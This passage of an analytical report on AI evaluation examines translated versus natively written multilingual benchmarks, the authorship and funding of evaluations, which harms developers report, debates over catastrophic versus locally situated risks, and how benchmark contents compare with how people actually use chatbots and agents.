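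*Global PIQA* avoided the cost of paying writers by offering them authorship of the paper instead. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries took part, and about 60% of the natively written items involve local foods, customs or other cultural knowledge. The test covers many language varieties but has only 100 natively written items for each. If a model gets 80 of them right, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 percentage points either way. The writers were also mostly language-technology researchers, whereas projects such as Samiksha involve the wider community.

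Inventories can disagree about which benchmarks are native. Uppadhyay and colleagues find the highest share of natively written content in Sub-Saharan Africa and attribute this to benchmarks "created from scratch", including IrokoBench. But Mustafa and Wu give IrokoBench 0 out of 2 for native data, and *Global PIQA* lists it among benchmarks with professional or human-checked translations. If the 2026 inventory coded IrokoBench as native, the true share of translated pairs is above 56%.

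Mustafa and Wu class eight of their 37 benchmarks as fully native, two as fully translated, two as synthetic and 25 as mixtures. They also describe translation from English as the dominant method, but confirming this would require knowing how much of the material in the 25 mixtures was translated from English.

### How translation changes a question

Some MMLU items ask for a moral judgment and include the word "Wrong" in their answer options. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined a French version made with the translation service DeepL, which translated "Wrong" as "Faux". "Faux" means false or incorrect, and a French speaker would not use it to condemn an action, but the answer key stayed the same. A model that answered correctly in English failed in French. A reader who saw only the score might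 blame the model's French or its moral reasoning for an error in the translated item.

Thellmann and colleagues estimated the effect of translation errors using 651 translated items from three benchmarks. Language models marked the errors, and eight other models answered the items in both English and translation. These eight models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer a translated item correctly if it had at least one marked error, after adjusting for whether they had solved the English original. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of cases. The estimated loss was 6.76 points in each of those cases, or about 4.3 points averaged over all cases (0.63 × 6.76). The error rate is uncertain because GPT-5.2 agreed only partly with professional translators about where the errors were.

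They also estimated that removing the errors would hardly change the models' ranking. But their published equation assumes that a translation error has the same underlying effect on every model, so the analysis was unlikely to find a reversal in the ranking even if some models cope with bad translations better than others.

A question about American law is still about American law after an accurate translation into Chinese. To look for the effect of keeping the original subject matter, Wu and colleagues ranked 30 models on several benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one from votes on Chatbot Arena. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.68 for CMMLU, a set of questions from Chinese exams. It was 0.47 for MMLU machine-translated into Chinese and 0.49 for a version with human translation. Since human translation made so little difference, the content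 of the questions probably mattered more than the quality of the translation.

This is weaker evidence for native tests than Wu and colleagues suggest, because it concerns one native benchmark in one language, and two translated tests scored higher. The Chinese versions of ARC, a science test, and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, reached 0.82 and 0.86, so some subjects seem to translate well.

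Translated tests may also inherit contamination, which is the presence of test items in a model's training data. A model that has seen the English answers may do better on the same questions in Swahili. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked whether seven models did better on original items than on paraphrases. They found signs of contamination in 45.5% of model-language combinations for MGSM but only 1.7% for Global MMLU, a more recent translated test. Translation alone does not explain this difference, and the age of the test may matter more.

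### The case for translation

Translating a test keeps its questions the same across languages, unlike writing new items in each language. Suppose a model scores 90% on items originally written in Yoruba and 70% on items originally written in Thai. The model may be worse at Thai, or the Thai writers may have set harder questions. The second explanation is much less likely if both sets of items are accurate translations of the same questions.

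*Global PIQA* therefore has a second part, with 103 questions in 131 language varieties. Two English speakers wrote the questions with as few cultural references as possible, a program translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. Comparing the two parts helps separate knowledge of a language from knowledge of local life. In Lingala, for example, the best models score 92% on the translated part and 72% on the native part, although the native questions may be harder.

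Some questions have no equivalent in other languages. One draft item depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both, so the team dropped it from every version. They dropped two questions about compass directions from only the Ekpeye version, which has no words for north, south, east or west. This filtering makes the translated part fairer for comparing languages, but it also removes the questions that depend most on how a particular community speaks and lives. Native items are better for testing whether a model knows how a community lives.

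### Dialects, faulty items and private tests

An inventory that lists a test's language as "Arabic" does not show which variety of Arabic the test uses. The 110 people who wrote prompts for AraSafe, an Arabic safety benchmark, came from eight countries, but about two thirds were from Egypt. Many people also mix languages within a conversation or sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Singlish, spoken in Singapore, combines English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil.

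Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of their 27 safety benchmarks make no allowance for dialect or mixed speech. The number is approximate, because agreement on this question was low (a weighted kappa of 0.21) when a second coder rescored 12 of the 37 benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu then clarified their definitions and revised the scores.

Inventories also include faulty items. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) lists 2,234 incomplete questions in MILU, a benchmark for Indian languages that Uppadhyay and colleagues class as native. Faults in the two benchmarks it audits include references to a missing chart and answer options that point to missing statements. In the other benchmark, IndicIFEval, the natively written part had more flagged items than the translated part, at least in absolute numbers.

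Machine-translated tests can be worse. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined samples of Icelandic tests and found that fewer than 10% of the MMLU items were valid, though agreement among its raters was low. The Icelandic version of WinoGrande, the pronoun test, was much better because people had translated and adapted it. Each would count as one Icelandic dataset in an inventory. Other faults come from the English source and pass into every translation. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) changed 22 of the English questions in MGSM (8.8%) to make them clearer.

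Public inventories leave out the tests that AI companies keep private. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual benchmark. Only four reported safety tests in languages other than English. The developers of the other 19 may have run such tests without publishing them. Public tests can also go unused. Results from AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, hardly ever appear in these releases.

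## Tracing who writes and pays for evaluations, and which harms they test

Researchers use benchmark papers, the reports that developers publish with their models, and interviews to investigate who wrote a test, who paid for it, and why it covers one harm and not another. An inventory of languages and tasks can't provide this information.

### Who wrote the question-answering tests

Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, asked whether imbalances in a benchmark's questions match the makeup of the people who made it. They chose the 20 most cited benchmarks with active leaderboards and another 10 that appeared most often in 40 reports on leading or popular models. For each benchmark, Kraft and one of 12 outside annotators read the paper that introduced it and filled in the same questionnaire on who wrote the items, how the team recruited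 its labellers and whether the paper discussed social bias. The two readers agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.78.

People labelled or wrote items for 29 of the benchmarks, and 17 of the papers for those benchmarks give no demographic details about them. None of the 29 gives age, gender or ethnicity. Four mention where the workers came from or where the team recruited them, which was always the United States, Canada or North America in general. Half of the 30 teams hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

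Authors' employers are easier to trace because papers list them. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, co-wrote 13 of the 30 papers, and researchers at the University of Washington, also in Seattle, co-wrote eight. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) says that a few elite institutions create the most influential benchmarks, citing work that Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster published in 2021.

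To measure content, Kraft and colleagues linked the people, places and events in 20 of the datasets to Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia. A Wikidata entry can include a person's gender, occupation and religion, or a place's location. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, includes one about whether the Queen had any brothers or sisters, which links to the entry for Elizabeth II. Where a dataset had no links to Wikipedia, they used a program to predict which entry a name referred to.

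Men clearly outnumbered women in every test built from Wikipedia. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained words such as "he" or "man" and 49 contained words such as "she" or "woman". Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data. The United States made up 56% of the named locations in BoolQ and 31% in StrategyQA, both sets of yes/no questions.

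Anyone can repeat the word search, but the automatic matching of names to real people is less reliable. Kraft and colleagues report 480 real people in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with several kinds of athlete among the most common male occupations. Most characters in GSM8K are invented and have only a first name, so many of these matches are probably wrong. The findings on Wikipedia-based tests are more reliable because the questions usually concern real people and often include a link to the right article.

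Kraft and colleagues suggest that a lack of diversity among the makers may explain the imbalances. They could not test this statistically, because so few papers describe the people involved.

### Medical benchmarks and the word "Western"

*InclusionMed* (2026), a project to make medical AI evaluation more inclusive, collected 388 medical benchmarks released between May 2023 and September 2026, nearly all in the last two years of that period. The project team assigned each benchmark to the country of the first institution listed. The United States accounted for 37% and China for 32%. Critics often describe the makers of AI benchmarks as Western, but that description fits these recent medical benchmarks much less well than it fits the sample of question-answering tests.

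Benchmarks from Chinese institutions are not necessarily in Chinese. Going by the percentages, 124 of the 388 benchmarks list a Chinese institution first, but only 69 of the 388 include Chinese. If the language records are complete, at least 55 of the 124 do not test Chinese. English appears in 88% of the collection. The InclusionMed team acknowledges gaps in its country and language records. The first-listed institution is also a crude measure, since a joint project between hospitals in Beijing and Boston counts for only one country.

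The settings of the tasks are more American than the authorship. The team chose five benchmarks, with 1,034 tasks, for its own ranking of models. Of the 338 tasks for which it could identify a country, 318 were set in the United States. One of the five benchmarks is a private test that the team wrote using 312 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. These cases are convenient because each report includes a final diagnosis, which supplies the answer key, and a team anywhere in the world could have chosen them for the same reason.

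### Who runs the tests and who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) examined 75 public system cards, the reports in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. For each evaluation cited, it identified who carried it out and who funds that organization. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal to the developer. The rest came from a small set of outside evaluators that appear repeatedly in different companies' reports. In some cases, a developer helps fund the organization that evaluates its models.

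A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources provide most of the money. The researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. The comparison rules out chance, but it does not show that funders coordinate or influence results, because a young field with few willing donors would have similarly concentrated funding.

The 68% figure has several limits. It covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it can count a quick check the same as an investigation that took months. Developers often run benchmarks that outsiders wrote, so the share of tests a company runs can differ greatly from the share it designs. Developers also decide which outside results to include. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they have promoted somewhat alarming findings to their own advantage, through the access they give evaluators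 and what they feature in system cards. If so, the outside work that appears in the cards is the work that suited the developer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes a small group of outside evaluators, made up of four specialized private organizations (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, in the United States and Britain. Private evaluators often focus on particular risks, so the risks that outsiders test depend heavily on what a few organizations know how to do. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have not been able to examine the live systems that developers use internally. An Illinois law, SB 315, now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it. This should increase outside scrutiny, although each company will still hire its own auditor.

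FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how funding can become a problem even when the questions are good. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that its maker, Epoch AI, agreed to keep this secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI then advertised o3's score on the benchmark. Only a verbal agreement protected against training on the problems. None of this shows that the score was wrong, but readers did not know about the funding and so could not take it into account.

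Donors also support tests that governments intend to use. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, reports a $200,000 grant to Apart Research to study whether models manipulate people. The results are for the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the bloc's rules on general-purpose models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund instead. This would weaken the tie between a company and its evaluator, but the fund's managers would still have to decide which harms to test.

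*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares evaluation development by governments, government contractors, grant-funded outside organizations and the AI companies themselves. Each arrangement has drawbacks. Companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models, but outsiders may lack the skills and information that a good test requires.

### Which harms developers and outsiders report

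In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind gathered more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023. They sorted these into six areas of risk, including toxic language, misinformation, malicious use and environmental damage. Most of the tests examined only text, and several kinds of harm had very few tests or none.

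Most evaluations also looked at a model's output in isolation. In a forerunner of the study, Google DeepMind (2023) classified 85.6% of evaluations this way, while 9.1% examined human interaction and 5.3% examined wider social effects. Rauh and colleagues searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed tests from elsewhere.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, separated the tests that developers report from those that outsiders publish. They read 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They scored each on seven subjects, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand how the evaluation worked. The averages below combine their quarterly figures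 for the release reports.

| Subject | All 186 reports | 2022 (17 reports) | January to September 2025 (47 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
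| Working conditions of labellers and moderators | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The sharpest fall is in environmental reporting. Part of this fall could reflect a changing mix of developers, since many companies released their first models after 2022. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta published detailed results on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. However, the average for bias reporting rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023, though only 11 reports appeared in that quarter.

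Reuel and colleagues report an overall average score of 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for third parties. Release reports alone average 0.56, so the higher figure for developers probably includes reports they published later. The comparison favors third parties because their studies were selected and scored differently. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each subject by name and, apart from leaderboards, kept only peer-reviewed papers. A paper about bias will naturally describe its bias tests in detail, and it doesn't get a 0 for leaving out carbon emissions, whereas a release report is scored on all seven subjects. The scores still show that detailed outside work exists on subjects that developers barely mention, especially bias and unequal performance.

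Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows how much it paid its labellers or how much electricity a training run used. Just 8% of the release reports mention the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and third parties have published almost nothing on the subject.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that their organization plays down bias in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. A third said that toxic language gets more attention because companies already treat it as a risk to their reputation. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the motives fit the pattern in the reports.

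The scores measure how fully a developer describes an evaluation, so a badly designed test can get a 3. Reuel and colleagues excluded the joint reports that developers produce with organizations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, because these deal with risks, such as biological weapons, that fall outside the study's seven subjects. The study therefore can't show whether the field neglects bias and focuses on catastrophic risks instead.

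### The dispute over priorities

Orembo (2026), of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that international testing concentrates on what powerful models can do, such as deceiving people or helping with a biological attack. Orembo accepts that these dangers deserve attention but objects that many harms arise only when an institution uses a system. A credit-scoring program may shut informal workers out of borrowing, a welfare system may offer no way to appeal, and a medical translation model may fail in a language that nobody tested. A model could pass every test of dangerous capabilities and still cause such harms, particularly in countries where courts and regulators have few resources to remedy them.

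In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) accept that evaluators should prioritize severe harm but argue that current tests miss the ways it could happen in Africa. Their threshold for severe harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage equal to 5% of a country's GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic also refer to thousands of deaths but put the economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars. Laws in California and New York set it at about $1 billion.

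| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 122% | over 24,000% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 0.8% | 154% |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 0.03% | 5.6% |

A loss of $200 billion would be serious for Britain, but reserves, insurance and borrowing could cover much of it. The same loss would exceed Kenya's annual output. An accident that destroyed all of that output might barely count as catastrophic by the developers' standard.

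The 5% rule corrects this, but it sets a lower threshold than the American laws' $1 billion only for countries with a GDP below $20 billion. For Kenya, the threshold is more than six times as high as in the American laws. The rule also scales the financial threshold to the size of the country, but not the death threshold. Thousands of deaths would be a far larger share of the population in São Tomé and Príncipe, which has roughly 230,000 people, than in Kenya.

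Ireri and colleagues explain why location matters by dividing risk into a hazard, a weakness that lets it do damage, and the people or systems exposed to it. They compare AI testing to the global malaria campaign that began in 1955, which used much the same spraying strategy everywhere and failed in much of Africa, where public health systems were too weak to support it. Today, only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

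These figures describe conditions in which an AI error could do more damage, but they don't show that such errors have happened. There is better evidence that tests overlook these conditions. In the five medical benchmarks that *InclusionMed* uses, only 27 of 2,331 scoring criteria assess whether a model adapts its advice to the local context and available resources.

Ireri and colleagues would nevertheless exclude many of the harms that concern Orembo. They include only harms that are sudden and would not have happened without advanced AI. They class 1,000 deaths spread over a decade as a social impact that needs different methods. A credit-scoring system that gradually excludes people from borrowing would not qualify either, however many people it affected.

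The case for putting catastrophic risks first is that they could kill people everywhere. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay that criticizes evaluation organizations, starts from experts' warnings that AI could cause human extinction. It adds that many forecasts place the danger during development, before anyone deploys the AI systems. If that is right, the quality of a country's clinics and courts would make little difference. Even a very small probability could justify a large effort, because a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 80,000.

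That calculation supports more testing only if the tests reduce the danger. The essay itself argues from the same premise that companies should have to prove their systems safe, and objects that evaluation organizations instead let them continue until someone proves a system dangerous. Apollo Research (2024), which tests models for catastrophic risks, also acknowledged that the field was "nowhere near having good coverage of all relevant risks". A shortage of tests for local harms therefore does not mean that tests for catastrophic ones were adequate.

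The two positions overlap on misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Ireri and colleagues conclude that Africa is unlikely to produce its own forms of misalignment, so most of the testing could serve every country. But they expect unfamiliar conditions to reveal failures that familiar ones do not, which gives people who care only about catastrophe a reason to test in African settings too.

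Some of the remaining disputes are factual, so evidence could change minds. People disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how well results from wealthy countries predict a system's behaviour elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the two kinds of testing compete for money, because a donor who pays for tests on biological weapons might never have funded an audit of a welfare system.

Other disagreements are about values. Someone who cares about total losses will treat $200 billion of damage the same in any country, while someone who cares about recovery will consider it much worse in Kenya. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether a small chance of mass death outweighs the near-certain exclusion of many people from credit or welfare. They can also disagree about whether people exposed to a risk should help choose the tests, even if experts elsewhere would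 have chosen the same ones.

### Benchmarking as a structural injustice

In an August 2026 paper, Branford and Kraft argue that the field's reliance on benchmarks is unjust as well as inaccurate. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used "oppression" to mean social processes that hold back people's ability to develop and express themselves. They find four of Young's five forms of oppression in benchmarking.

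They see exploitation when many researchers work to raise scores but large companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products. Marginalization affects laboratories that can't afford the computing power to compete, and researchers who get little recognition for work on less common languages. Powerlessness affects data workers who must follow a client's strict instructions, and members of the public who can't check the scores. Cultural imperialism, in Young's sense, occurs when a dominant group's outlook becomes the standard for everyone. They give the example of Perspective API, an automated tool for scoring toxic language that many researchers adopted despite its biases.

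This can happen without anyone acting badly, since for Young a structural injustice can result from many people following normal and acceptable practices. Branford and Kraft add the philosopher Maeve McKeown's distinction between "pure" injustices, which nobody has the power to prevent; "avoidable" ones, which powerful agents could change but do not; and "deliberate" ones, which powerful agents maintain for their own gain. Branford and Kraft place benchmarking in the avoidable category because large companies benefit from the system and have the means to reform it.

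They raise and answer two objections. The first is that anyone can publish or use a benchmark, and they reply that only wealthy institutions can fully exploit the gains. The second is that advanced research may simply be expensive, and they reply that the expense looks unavoidable only because benchmarks define progress so narrowly.

The word "avoidable" raises a more serious difficulty because it implies a workable, fairer alternative. Without public benchmarks, customers and regulators would have to rely more on reputation and marketing, which favour the same large companies. A small laboratory can use a public test to show that its model matches a famous one, and outside researchers can use one to expose a company's failures. Branford and Kraft accept that no better alternative exists yet. They recommend local, recurring evaluations in which the people affected can deliberate and object.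 Such evaluations might be fairer, but they require time and money, which marginalized communities often lack.

The argument also depends on Branford and Kraft's claim that a benchmark full of Western questions discourages developers from collecting other training data, since such data would not raise the score. They do not measure this effect. It is plausible, but developers also have customers in India and Brazil, and might collect Hindi or Portuguese data to serve them even if it did not raise their scores.

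The argument is easier to defend if it is limited to what one company can do alone. A large AI company could describe its labellers, pay for tests in more languages and disclose which benchmarks it has funded. It doesn't need its rivals' agreement, so failing to do these things is avoidable in the ordinary sense. Changing what the whole field regards as progress is harder, because one company can pay for a Swahili benchmark but can't make journalists or competitors care about the results. Young's vocabulary also fits some people in the argument better than others. Young described marginalized people as those "the system of labour cannot or will not use", which seems too strong for a salaried researcher who ranks low on a leaderboard.

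### Association and cause

Records of authorship and funding can show that certain institutions and kinds of content occur together, but they are weak evidence that one produced the other. Even the association is hard to measure in the sample that Kraft and colleagues studied, because so many of the authors worked at prominent North American institutions that the sample has few benchmarks from elsewhere for comparison.

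A test's gender balance may come from its source material rather than its authors' backgrounds. WinoGrande and HellaSwag, both tests of everyday reasoning, had the most even balance of men and women, while the reading test DROP had a large gap. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI co-wrote all three, so the institution can't explain the difference. DROP takes its passages from history articles and summaries of American football games, which are mostly about men. Its authors' backgrounds may have influenced that choice, but a team with a different background could have picked the same passages because they contain many numbers to reason about.

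Rules and incentives can have similar effects. The Colombian founding dates in SimpleQA, for example, suited the benchmark's requirement that each question have one unchanging answer. Funding might also matter, but a funder who cares about biological weapons may choose an evaluator who already works on them, in which case the grant would not have shaped the evaluator's interests.

An institution's address is also a poor guide to a person's background. A researcher in Seattle may have grown up in Lagos, and the people who wrote the questions may have worked for a contractor in a third country. Lists of employers provide no evidence for or against the separate claim that authors from marginalized groups notice problems that others miss.

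To test directly whether writers' backgrounds affect what evaluations cover, researchers could give two groups with different backgrounds the same instructions, sources and pay. Coders could then compare the groups' questions without knowing who wrote them. If the questions still differed in which people, places or harms they covered, the writers' backgrounds would be a much more likely cause.

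## Comparing tested skills with what people use AI for

To measure how closely a suite's contents match what people do, researchers sort test items and real activities into the same categories and compare the share in each. The activities can be the jobs people hold or the requests they type into a chatbot. Records of authorship and funding don't measure this match, but they help explain why a suite covers one subject and not another.

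### Measuring a mismatch

Suppose an evaluator sorts the items of a suite and a sample of chatbot requests into three categories.

| Category | Share of test items | Share of requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 70% | 10% | +60 points |
| Writing | 20% | 30% | −10 points |
| Advice | 10% | 60% | −50 points |

For each category k, the share difference is t_k − u_k, where t_k is the category's share of the test and u_k is its share of requests. The evaluator can summarize the whole suite with the overlap, Σ min(t_k, u_k), which here is 10 + 20 + 10, or 40%. The overlap reaches 100% only when every category's share of the test equals its share of requests.

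The result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the categories. If programming and writing are merged, the combined category has 90% of the items and 40% of the requests, and the overlap rises to 50% although no item has changed. Merging categories can raise the overlap but never lower it, so broad categories can make a suite look closer to actual use.

### Agent benchmarks and American jobs

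*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares shares in this way for tests of AI agents, systems that carry out a task step by step, for instance by clicking through a website or editing files. It covers 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. Its categories come from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and include 23 fields, such as legal work, and 41 activities that occur in many jobs, such as getting information.

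GPT-5 read each task's instructions and picked every category that applied from a list, so most tasks were assigned to more than one field. To save money, the researchers used a sample of 10,288 tasks, drawing batches of five from a benchmark until new batches added almost no new categories. When two people checked 90 of the tasks, agreement was about 90%.

Computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, dominated the benchmarks. Several other fields that people largely do on computers hardly appeared.

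| Field | Share of the field's work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Management makes up about 7% of American jobs, so its share difference is roughly −5.6 points. The gap for legal work is probably much smaller because few Americans work in law.

Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of 23 fields (56.5%) and 35 of 41 activities (85.4%). These figures look better than the shares because one task is enough for a field to count as covered.

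The benchmarks concentrated on two work activities, getting information and working with computers, and seldom required an agent to deal with other people. Wang and colleagues contrast this focus with the two activities' small shares of employment, 3.1% and 2.4%, calculated by weighting each job by the activity's importance in it. But an equal division among the 41 activities would give each one 2.4%, so these two are about as important as the average activity, which weakens the contrast. The scarcity of tasks that involve dealing with other people is better evidence of a skew, because it affects one of O*NET's four broad groups of activities.

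The numbers for small fields are rough. A check of 90 tasks would include only about one from management, too few to show how well GPT-5 recognizes management work. The sampling method preserves the range of categories but not their shares. Three benchmarks supply 68% of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the sample, so counting every task could produce quite different percentages.

Wang and colleagues put computer and mathematical occupations at 7.6% of US employment, while Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, put them at 4%. Programming is heavily over-tested relative to either figure. The higher figure may come from double counting, because O*NET splits some official occupations into several, and assigning the official headcount to each part counts the same workers more than once.

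Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to state and a computer can check the answers. They accept that better programming could speed up work in many fields. An agent that helps a manager may well write code to analyse a budget, but it also has to work out what an ambiguous request means, and testing whether code runs reveals little about that skill.

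### How GDPval chose its occupations

For OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the economy instead. They selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, then looked within each sector for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if GPT-4o judged at least 60% of its O*NET tasks to be digital, with more weight on important or frequent tasks. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

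Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Other experts judged the results by comparing unlabeled work from a model and a human. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, no other benchmark covered more fields or activities than this one. The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation, regardless of how many people do the job, so wages determine which occupations are included but not how much weight each one gets.

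When occupations are ranked by total wages (the number of workers multiplied by their average pay), one with 100,000 people earning $150,000 each ($15 billion) ranks above one with 300,000 people earning $40,000 each ($12 billion). Ranking by headcount would reverse the order.

Unpaid work has no wages and mostly falls outside GDP. The rule covers a hospital clerk who sorts out a patient's insurance claim but not a woman who does the same for her father at home, although she might find a chatbot just as useful. Informal work is also largely missing, because the wage figures come from a survey of employers, which leaves out street traders and other self-employed people.

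The choice of country also matters. A 5% threshold would include agriculture in Kenya but not in the United States, where agriculture falls far below it. The digital requirement would then exclude most Kenyan farmers, leaving mainly people who do agricultural work in offices.

Patwardhan and colleagues call GDPval a limited first version. Their list of omissions includes manual labour, tacit knowledge and communication between people, but not unpaid work, informal work or other economies. Since they aim to anticipate AI's economic effects, paid work in a large economy is a reasonable place to start. GDPval's explicit selection rule also lets readers work out who is missing, which is much harder with a benchmark like GLUE, whose makers asked colleagues for ideas. The score is misleading if read as a measure of how useful a model is to people in general.

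GDPval's instructions are also more complete than many real requests. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

### What people ask chatbots to do

Usage studies cover some of the activity outside paid work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts, so no researcher had to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. About 10% of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, and 4.2% concerned programming.

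OpenAI has since published a larger series. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that 67.8% of requests in September 2026 were unrelated to work. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 73%, because OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample and revised the earlier months. In the new series, the non-work share rose from 48.4% in July 2024. Practical advice was the largest topic in September, at 28.1%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, and coding help made up 4.6%.

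Anthropic found that in its chat product and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Computer and mathematical work accounted for roughly 30% of the use of Claude. Whether agent benchmarks contain too much programming therefore depends on what they are compared with.

| Comparison | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
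| US jobs, Wang and colleagues | Computer and mathematical occupations | 7.6% |
| US jobs, Anthropic | Computer and mathematical occupations | 4% |
| Claude | Tasks typical of those occupations | About 30% |
| ChatGPT, September 2026 | Requests for coding help | 4.6% |

The ChatGPT figure underestimates how much people use OpenAI's models for programming. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage. It omits company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and states that business and technical uses are probably under-represented.

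Even at work, people use ChatGPT for a different mix of tasks than the agent benchmarks emphasize. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decisions accounted for 21.6% of American work use and computer tasks for 6.7%. Researchers can now make this comparison for other countries using OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), which introduced data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries.

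Records of the tasks people bring to AI are a poor guide to their occupations. For example, a manager's request for help with a spreadsheet formula is counted as computer work. Managers made up 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* similarly found that, excluding generic work such as writing emails, 43.5% of work messages from a sample of American ChatGPT users involved tasks from an occupation other than the user's.

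### How use varies by country

AI use remains uneven across countries. Anthropic reports that India had the second-largest share of Claude.ai use in November 2025, at 5.8%, though it has more than a sixth of the world's people. ChatGPT has a broader reach. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. An English-only suite would not test the languages that most of these users write in.

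The same report found the fastest relative growth since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, but a region that starts with few users can multiply that number and still have a small share. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) also describes the gap between countries as closing, and ranks 144 countries by messages per person. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose most in the ranking in the second quarter of 2026. A country can overtake others in the ranking even while the gap between the top and the bottom grows.

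People in different countries also ask for different things. Making or analysing images and other media accounted for 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A suite that matched the worldwide shares would give these tasks too little weight for Brazilian users.

### Whether use should set the weights

To estimate how often a typical ChatGPT request gets a good answer, an evaluator should weight the test categories by use. A suite with no items on practical advice would miss more than a quarter of those requests. The evaluator can apply the weights after testing, even if every category has the same number of items, as in GDPval.

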